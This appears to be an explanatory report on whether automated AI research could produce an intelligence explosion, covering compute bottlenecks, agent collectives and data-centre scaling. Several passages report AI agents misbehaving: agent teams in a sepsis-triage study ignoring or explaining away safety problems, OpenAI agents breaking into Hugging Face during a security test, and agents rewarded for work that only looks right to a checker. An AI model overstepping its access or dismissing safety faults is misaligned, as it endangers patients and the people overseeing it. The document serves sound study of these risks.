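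The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the return for image-recognition software at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. Four of these five estimates are above 1. Eth and Davidson also mention preliminary Epoch work that suggests a return of at least 1.4 for language models.

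Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in each field, but AI researchers also got far more computing power for experiments during those years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, the estimates overstate how much researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The image-recognition estimate also concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model.

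A separate Forethought analysis put the chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. That seems fair, since estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1. Progress could be fast even with a return below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a return of 0.7 when full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Progress would be slowing throughout, but people would have very little time to react.

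All these calculations treat more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative is to separate efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power produces) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). Greater efficiency lets AI do more of the work it can already do, but a company whose models can't judge which results to trust may gain little from running a million copies.

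### When experiments need chips as well as thought

AI research also requires experiments, which use chips. A common model of how research output depends on thinking and experiments is a constant-elasticity function, in which one number, the *elasticity of substitution*, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, plenty of thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly determines the result.

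Take an elasticity of 0.5 and give thinking (*L*) and chips for experiments (*E*) equal weight. The function then simplifies to

research effort = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*)

With one unit of each, research effort is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to about 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to almost 2. Even unlimited thinking would only double research effort, because 1/*L* can't fall below zero and 1/*E* stays at 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes the software improve about 1.5 times faster, but the gain then fades as ideas get harder to find.

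But the result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.8, unlimited researchers would raise effort 16-fold, and at 0.9 they would raise it 512-fold. The elasticity also probably doesn't stay constant over such a wide range. The function treats the two inputs alike, so somebody who had fitted it when AI researchers had a tiny fraction of today's chips would have concluded that no amount of extra hardware could more than double the output of the same staff, which seems clearly wrong. The function probably works reasonably well for moderate changes but poorly for extreme ones.

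A company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Suppose it starts with one unit of chips for each, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, and its AI researchers then become 100 times more efficient. If it leaves the chips where they are, research effort rises from 1 to 1.98. The best division would put about 91% of the chips into experiments and raise effort to 3.3. Even with perfect AI researchers, effort could not exceed 4 unless the company took chips from its customers or bought more.

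If the elasticity is below 1, research would still need resources after the thinking is automated, and allocating chips would become the main decision. Automated researchers could propose thousands of good experiments, and whoever approves the computing budget would determine how many are run. The company could let an AI decide this too, but chips would still be scarce, and moving them away from customers would cost revenue.

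If the elasticity is above 1, the company should instead spend a growing share of its chips on running AI researchers as they become more efficient. How companies divide their chips is therefore some evidence about the elasticity. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This fits an elasticity above 1, but it may only mean that the models had become good enough to be worth running, and the share probably started out very small.

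### What the data on bottlenecks show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for acceleration changes with the elasticity. In the notation used above, the software loop accelerates on a fixed stock of chips in these cases:

- Elasticity above 1: λ must exceed β, as before.
- Elasticity of exactly 1: λ multiplied by the weight of thinking in research must exceed β.
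- Elasticity below 1: β must be negative, which means that ideas would have to get *easier* to find.

In the middle case, where thinking and chips have equal weight, the values 0.6 and 0.4 no longer produce acceleration, because half of 0.6 is 0.3, which is less than 0.4. Each doubling then takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. Epoch's estimate for image recognition would also halve, from 1.4 to 0.7. In the last case, Whitfill and Wu consider acceleration implausible because it would require a negative β, and a constant number of human researchers would then already make progress accelerate.

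They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that would suggest chips can easily replace people. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

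But the largest models also grew in those years, so an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive even as each unit of computation got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of such experiments instead of raw computing power, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

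The data are too thin to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

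Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Epoch expects at least some dependence, because such dependence is common in the rest of the economy.

The two estimates differ mainly over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. This is a one-time gain, though, and the bottleneck would disappear only if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power that experiments and training runs need, as they have in the past. That would be enough if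 the useful experiments involve models at a fixed level of ability. If they always involve models close to the latest one, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments, because the company uses the saved computing power to make its latest model more capable.

Some past improvements in algorithms may also have worked only because companies were using more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm adds nothing until the company can train a model big enough to benefit from it. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then discover excellent algorithms and be unable to use them. Past growth in algorithmic efficiency would also be a poor guide to what would happen if training runs stopped growing,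 because researchers measured it while they were growing four- to fivefold a year.

Whether the need for more chips can be avoided therefore depends on how well the substitutes work. The known ones are better choices of experiment, experiments that use less computing power, and more reliable extrapolation. If automated researchers can supply these in abundance, a fixed stock of chips may support much more research, unless each substitute ultimately has to be checked at full scale, which would use up the chips it was meant to save.

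### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply the return to research by how much research effort rises when AI's ability increases, and by how much AI's ability rises when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its study of Anthropic. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. For the product to exceed 1, each further point would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher.

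The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If AI now makes research staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, the gain is about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff time is only one input to research, so the true gain may be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

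This conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, with all else equal, the required gain per point falls from 15% to about 9%, almost exactly the estimated gain. With tenfold growth, the highest figure Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to about 7%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI agents, which would raise the required gain again. The estimate is also an average, so it would not show a recent change. If the fourfold gain had come over the last nine points instead of all 16, the loop would already meet the condition.

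A self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to part of AI development. Some of the things AI is best at improving, such as how fast code runs, have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts AI can't improve account for most of the cost. They also think an acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as optimising algorithms, is more likely in the near term than one in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. A narrow acceleration would not be enough for superintelligence unless it led to more general methods of learning.

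There are also feedback loops beyond the one in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced quickly enough, presumably because AI kept taking over the tasks that were limiting progress.

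This pathway needs different people to cooperate. A loop that runs through the whole economy needs customers who buy what AI produces, investors who put the proceeds into more research, and firms in many industries that let AI do part of their work. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the wider literature on growth and found that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, has a much more reliable effect in the models they reviewed.

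### How long an acceleration could last

Even if the loop started to accelerate, the acceleration would have to last for some time to produce a superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that hyperbolic growth will be sustained is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not given the evidence it requires. A singularity needs many doublings in a row, each faster than the last, while ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical limits get closer. That is harder to believe than a single faster doubling. Thorstad adds that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength.

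Thorstad's argument is strong against anything like infinite growth but weaker against the claim that AI could reach superintelligence, which takes a finite number of doublings. If ability rises by one step whenever effective compute grows tenfold, the thousandfold improvement in the table above, or about ten doublings, equals three steps. Nobody knows whether three such steps would take AI from the level of an ordinary person to that of a large research field. If they would, an acceleration that lasted for only ten doublings would still get AI there in about three years, compared with ten in the slowing case.

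Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated what could happen if the acceleration eventually ran out. The central quantity is how much further gain each gain in research ability produces in the next generation of AI, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. As with the reproduction number of an epidemic, gains grow from one generation to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the simulations, the number always falls below 1 eventually, because ideas get steadily harder to find as AI approaches the limit of the current paradigm.

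| Strength of feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev offers these figures as illustrations of how the model behaves, not as forecasts. No data exist for choosing the strength of feedback. The 24 years until AGI come from expert surveys that gave dates around 2050. If that figure were 12, the 72-year gap without feedback would shrink to 36. Burtsev also assumes that AGI lies at 50% of what the current paradigm can reach and superintelligence at 80%. If superintelligence were at 90%, the gap would grow to 192 years, and if it were beyond the limit, AI would never reach it without a new paradigm.

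In the simulations, a short acceleration can have a lasting effect. With a feedback strength of 3, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI. AI still goes from AGI to superintelligence in 12 years instead of 72, because it keeps the ability it gained. Feedback also shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence far more than the time to AGI, so if AGI arrives somewhat earlier than expected, superintelligence could follow much sooner than expected.

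In this model, the length of a development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. However many researchers a company has, a gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 2, gains grow at most fourfold a year when a new generation takes six months, and at most twofold when it takes a year. Part of each cycle is computation, and part is people evaluating a model and deciding whether to use it. As the research got faster, those decisions would therefore matter more, and people would be more tempted to skip them.

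A loop can also run through several companies. In a simulation by Burtsev, three developers that learned a great deal from each other's work got from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although none could have sustained an acceleration alone. Three developers that shared almost nothing took 6.1 years, even though the leading one had stronger feedback of its own and shorter cycles. The numbers are again invented, but the mechanism is realistic, because AI researchers publish papers, change jobs and copy rivals' methods. Whether a company shares its results may therefore affect the pace for everyone, including companies that would otherwise have slowed down.

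### What divides the experts

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards extremely advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in at least some important areas.

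Much of the disagreement was about the tasks that AI can't yet do. If they are similar to the ones it has already taken over, AI will probably take them over too, and each one will make the next easier. But companies may have automated the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, in which case quick progress on those only means that they reach the difficult ones sooner. Researchers may also keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't do. AI research could then move very fast and still depend on people.

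Experts also disagreed about how much improvement more research would bring. AI could automate nearly everything and progress could still level off if the extra effort produced too little improvement to keep the feedback loop going. An expert who expects this can agree with an optimist about how much work AI will do, so evidence about automation won't settle their dispute.

Both groups can also explain away evidence against their views. Toner and colleagues cite models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic may conclude that the models lack general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that the problem will soon disappear.

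Some observations would still help to separate the two views:

- If researchers at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds, people will probably remain necessary for longer.
- If companies give a growing share of their experimental computing power to experiments that AI designed, they presumably trust its research taste.
- If models move quickly from engineering to running experiments, and from there to proposing them and setting a research strategy, the remaining tasks are probably not a different kind of problem. In 2025 there were no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting strategy, and Toner and colleagues warn that clear signs of progress on these might appear only shortly before full automation.
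- If AI learns unfamiliar tasks from less and less data as research becomes more automated, the gains are likely to spread beyond AI research.

The speed of progress is a limited guide to whether acceleration would continue. In Burtsev's model, a company with enough chips and staff can improve its AI quickly even while the reproduction number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 looks like ordinary acceleration. Measuring whether each gain in ability adds more to research than the last one did would be more useful, but it requires data from inside the companies.

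The elasticity between thinking and experiments may be easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a company could randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents in place of the extra staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

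## Large teams of AI agents working as one organisation

The software feedback loop would lead to superintelligence by making each AI better than the last. Superintelligence might also come from many AIs working together, even if none of them were much more able than a person. People achieve far more in organisations than any of them could alone. Even if AI stopped improving at roughly human level, a company could run a very large number of copies as an agent collective.

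Supplying enough hours of work would not be hard. Genewein and colleagues set a bar for superintelligence that amounts to 300,000 person-years of work in about a year. An AI copy working day and night puts in more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so about 70,000 copies thinking at human speed would be enough. But the copies would also need expert skills, because 70,000 ordinary people could not do the work of a research field however long they worked. The copies' results would also have to fit together.

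### How a group can outperform its members

A manager, which can itself be an AI, can split a project into parts and give each part to a different agent. The agents can specialise, either through extra training or by reading everything relevant to their part. They save what they find in shared files so that other agents don't have to rediscover it. Human organisations work this way too, but an organisation of AI agents can also make copies of its best agent.

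Larger groups are harder to coordinate. If every agent talks to every other, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 pairs for nine agents and about 450,000 for 950. Making one of the 950 agents a manager reduces the number of conversations, but that agent then has to understand 949 reports. Large companies add layers of managers to handle this, and information gets lost between the layers. Agents that read quickly and share files would probably lose less of it.

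Groups can also correct their members' mistakes. If 101 agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The errors of identical copies are not independent, though, so a vote among 101 of them may be little more accurate than one copy's answer.

Long tasks raise a similar problem. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that buys something for a company in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, all six work only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 80% per step, the figure falls to 26%. If a second agent notices every failure and repeats the failed step once, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99%, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 53% to 94%. Most of this benefit disappears if the second agent can't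 tell when a step has failed.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. In financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. In planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. These were small teams of 2025 models, so the percentages may not carry over to thousands of newer agents. But the difference between the two kinds of task probably will, because agents can't work on steps at the same time when each step depends on the one before.

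Agents could coordinate through a market instead of a manager, selling services to each other at prices that reflect scarcity. Nobody would have to understand the whole project, but buyers would still have to know whether the work they pay for is any good. Ding and Wang warn that without reliable information about identity, ability and results, such a market becomes a "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good work from bad pay only an average price and the best suppliers leave. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs online markets, so they have some interest in their broader claim that commercial markets are an especially good place for agents to learn. The lemons problem is a standard result in economics, however, and it could be worse for AI agents if a supplier with a bad reputation can start again as a fresh copy.

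### How fast the AI population could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running AI by tenfold yearly growth in how efficiently it runs. Genewein and colleagues use a more conservative threefold figure for efficiency, but they also cite evidence that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or even 13-fold. Some of that fall comes from price competition, which doesn't increase the number of copies the same chips can run.

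The table shows how long a hypothetical population of one million AIs would take to reach eight billion, about the number of people alive.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to reach eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips and algorithms, but no growth in spending | 4.5-fold | 6.0 |
| The same, with spending growing 2.5-fold a year | 11.25-fold | 3.7 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate | 25-fold | 2.8 |

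Even the slowest version takes only six years, so the choice of growth rate matters less than one might expect. But the figures in all three rows depend on each copy's ability staying the same and on companies using the extra computing power to run copies. So far, companies have used much of it to build better and larger models. If the newest model needed ten times as much computation as its predecessor, 25-fold growth would shrink to 2.5-fold for copies of that model. The two faster rows also require people to keep paying for more chips and the power to run them.

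Eight billion AI agents could all do useful research only if a person or another AI found enough work for them that can be done in parallel.

### A search through 1.9 billion groups of proteins

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a large group of Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

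The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. These enzymes are already important tools in biotechnology, and researchers look for new ones in databases that double in size every four years. In Anthropic's paper on the search, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A human expert can notice something odd that nobody thought to look for, but there are billions of sequences, too many for a person to read. Conventional software can go through that many, but it sorts them by features somebody chose in advance.

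In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

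The discovery came outside the main line of investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed a report. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, but lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

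People did most of the work before and after the agents' part. They had collected and sequenced the DNA, chosen this family of enzymes, and built the software in which the agents ran. They also reviewed the 19 reports and, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes, did all the laboratory work. Their experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but not yet that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

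A dispute over credit makes it harder to judge how much the agents contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, belonged to a team that had studied the same enzymes for four years. The team had shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks a likelier explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

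Yoon and colleagues have session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats by examining the DNA. These are good evidence of what happened during the 21.5 hours, but not of how people came to choose this family of enzymes or what they already knew about it. If Mestre is right, people supplied more of the judgement than the announcement implies. If Anthropic is right, the agents noticed in a day something specialists had thought worth studying for years. That wouldn't mean they did four years of work in a day, because noticing a system is only the start of finding out what it does.

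The dispute could also lead scientists to stop showing unpublished work to AI systems for fear of losing credit, even if no company has ever misused such work.

### A conjecture about class groups

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory by a team of AI agents and one mathematician. Here a computer could check the result, so the human contribution was different.

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in exactly one way, but this is not true in some larger number systems. For example, adding the square root of −5 to the whole numbers gives 6 two factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Such number systems belong to *imaginary quadratic fields*. Each field has a *class group*, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The *5-torsion* is a smaller group inside the class group, made up of the elements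 whose fifth power is the identity, the group's version of 1.

In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of the 5-torsion is exactly 2. Its size is always a power of 5, so the average would be 2 if, for example, three-quarters of the groups had one element and the rest had five. They predicted the same average for every other odd prime. The case of 3 had been proved in 1971, but for 5 nobody had even shown that the average stays below some fixed limit, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The best earlier result, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly with the fourth root of the range of fields, which would be about 1,000 for a range of a trillion.

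The new 191-page proof shows that the average is exactly 2. Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the argument. The second paper, of 70 pages, implies that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. Cogentic also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, which checked them without any extra axioms.

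Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, also a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) relays DeepMind's account that Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. Pagano also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2.

It is hard to tell how much the guidance mattered. A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic, including one that gives a faster proven method of factoring whole numbers. People contributed nothing to these papers after the initial prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). So the agents don't always need a mathematician to guide them. But people presumably chose the problems and decided which results to publish, and an expert's hint probably helps most on problems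 where the agents would otherwise get stuck.

Both projects are good evidence that groups of agents can do original research, but weaker evidence that a group can do things its members can't. A single agent with the same total computing power might have found the same results more slowly.

### Why a team can behave worse than its members

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams, but measured safety, not overall ability. They tested five Anthropic models. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other.

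One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to $1,445, and the budget covered only 14 treatments. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

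With some models, teams of agents missed far more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another of the study's tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

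A large part of the explanation was *diffusion of responsibility*, known from psychological studies of bystanders who don't help because they assume somebody else will. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Another AI classified this behaviour from transcripts, so the rates of each response are less certain than the sepsis scores. Still, the pattern makes sense, because developers train agents to stick to their assignments, and if eight agents each stick to one module, none of them takes responsibility for the whole program.

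Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably help. A group chat improved results somewhat for two models. Having agents review each other's work failed to close the gap on the sepsis task, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager both write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code.

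This remedy requires very little human labour. AI agents wrote the document and served as the safety lead, and people only had to add some instructions for the manager. But people first had to notice that a team of well-behaved agents was behaving badly, which they could not have learned by testing the agents individually.

In that study all the agents served the same client. Agents that work for different people may have more trouble cooperating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements in four simulated settings where users shared resources. In one, each user had a separate assistant that knew that user's instructions and private notes and could exchange messages with the other assistants. In the other, a single assistant served everyone and could read all the notes. The group did worse with separate assistants.

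That favours central coordination, although some of the advantage may come from having all the information in one place. A real organisation could get the same benefit only if everyone let one AI read their private notes and trusted it to treat them fairly. Rival companies would probably refuse. A collective inside a single company avoids this problem, which is one reason to expect the largest collectives to form within companies.

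### The evaluation problem

Every method of coordinating agents depends on telling good work from bad. The *evaluation problem* is the difficulty of quickly and reliably measuring general ability once it exceeds human level. A collective can face a version of this problem even if no member is above human level, because the group produces more than people can read. In the DNA search, people saw 19 reports. If an agent discarded a more important candidate among the thousands of others, nobody may ever find out.

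Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Adding more agents doesn't solve this problem. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate discoveries, 1% of them right, and a checker accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 10 right candidates and about 50 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted results is right. With ten times as many agents, the proportion is the same, but people have about 600 results to go through instead of 60.

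If the agents also learn from the checker, its mistakes matter more, because the agents are rewarded for whatever it accepts, including some work that only looks right. Ding and Wang argue that an imperfect checker therefore limits how far a system can improve by learning from its own results.

There are several ways around the evaluation problem, and each works only in some fields:

- AIs can compete with each other. Chess programs are far better than any person, and it is still easy to rank them, because the rules decide who won.
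- AIs can make predictions, which people then compare with what happens. This can be slow. A test of whether a collective does ten years of research well may itself take years if the results have to prove themselves in use.
- People can break a large piece of work into parts small enough to check. This misses faults in how the parts fit together, and the sepsis teams had exactly that kind of fault.
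- Another AI can do the checking, if it is able enough and doesn't share the blind spots of the first.

Measuring a collective is harder than measuring a single model because the result also depends on how the agents work together. How safely the same model handled the sepsis task depended on whether one agent was responsible for the whole task, so a company would have to repeat its tests whenever it reorganised the team. It might also have to repeat them when the team grew, because a group of 10,000 agents may not behave like a group of nine.

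### What formal proof can replace

The people in these projects chose problems, gave agents access and authority, and judged results. Formal proof checking does the most to replace human judging, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. It also makes teamwork easier, because an agent can build on a result that Lean has accepted without knowing anything about the agent that proved it. This prevents a market for lemons. In the example with 1,000 candidates, only the 10 right answers would pass the check. A very large collective could therefore make rapid progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science even if most of its attempts were worthless.

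People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and tell important theorems from trivial ones. DeepMind could not have used a proof checker to decide that the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture was worth the computing power. AI can probably learn to choose problems too, since mathematicians' papers contain many hints about what they find important, and the agents in the DNA search were already opening their own tasks within a brief that people had written.

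Even with proof checking, agents need people to grant them access to resources. The agents in both projects used computing power assigned by a company, and a collective working on more practical problems would also need bank accounts, confidential data or control of machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Incidents like that make people less willing to grant access, and they also show that agents may take it without permission.

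Outside mathematics, a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and somebody has to find out whether the assumptions are true. Engineers can prove that a program or a chip design meets its specification. However many agents suggest experiments, biologists still have to test in living cells whether the repeats in a virus's DNA do anything useful for the virus. Experiments are therefore hard to avoid in biology, chemistry and medicine until simulations become accurate enough to replace them, and building such simulations takes experimental data.

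Other disagreements are about values rather than facts. Lean could verify that a sepsis program never exceeds its budget, and a clinical trial could count the patients the program misses, but neither can determine how many missed patients are acceptable for a given saving. A hospital could let a collective of AI agents decide that, but it would be handing them some of its authority.

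## More chips, power and data

A collective of 70,000 AI agents needs chips and power to run, and so do the experiments of a company that automates its own research. Scaling consists of buying more chips, powering them and finding more data to train on. Most of the people scaling depends on don't work for AI companies. Anthropic thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall, but accepts that chip fabrication or the growth of the power grid could limit it.

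### One data centre, from investment to operation

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas gives an idea of what one step of scaling takes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion and its power at about one gigawatt, roughly what the city of Seattle uses. About 3,000 people were working on the 875-acre site in July 2025. The developer, Crusoe, planned to have 1.2 gigawatts running two years after construction began.

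A project like this has six stages, which partly overlap:

| Stage | Who has to agree or work | Usual lead time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Boards, investors, lenders | Varies with the deal | Confidence in future revenue |
| Chips | Chip designers, factories, makers of factory equipment | About five months from final assembly to use, but years for a new factory | Memory chips, as of late 2025 |
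| Site and permits | Landowners, local officials, state regulators, sometimes voters | Varies by place | Local opposition |
| Power | Gas suppliers, utilities, grid operators | Quickest with gas turbines on site | Getting a gigawatt to one place |
| Construction | A few thousand workers | One to three years | Size of the project |
| Operation | Technicians and paying customers | Chips stay at the frontier for about four years | Earning back the cost |

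Construction times vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a site above a gigawatt, but four to five for Meta's Hyperion. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, about a third of a gigawatt, in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI wanted its second Colossus to reach a gigawatt within 12 months. Part of the usual lead time therefore reflects current practice, which a company in a hurry can change. Bigger projects still tend to take longer, so investors have to commit more money before they know how well the last generation of models sells.

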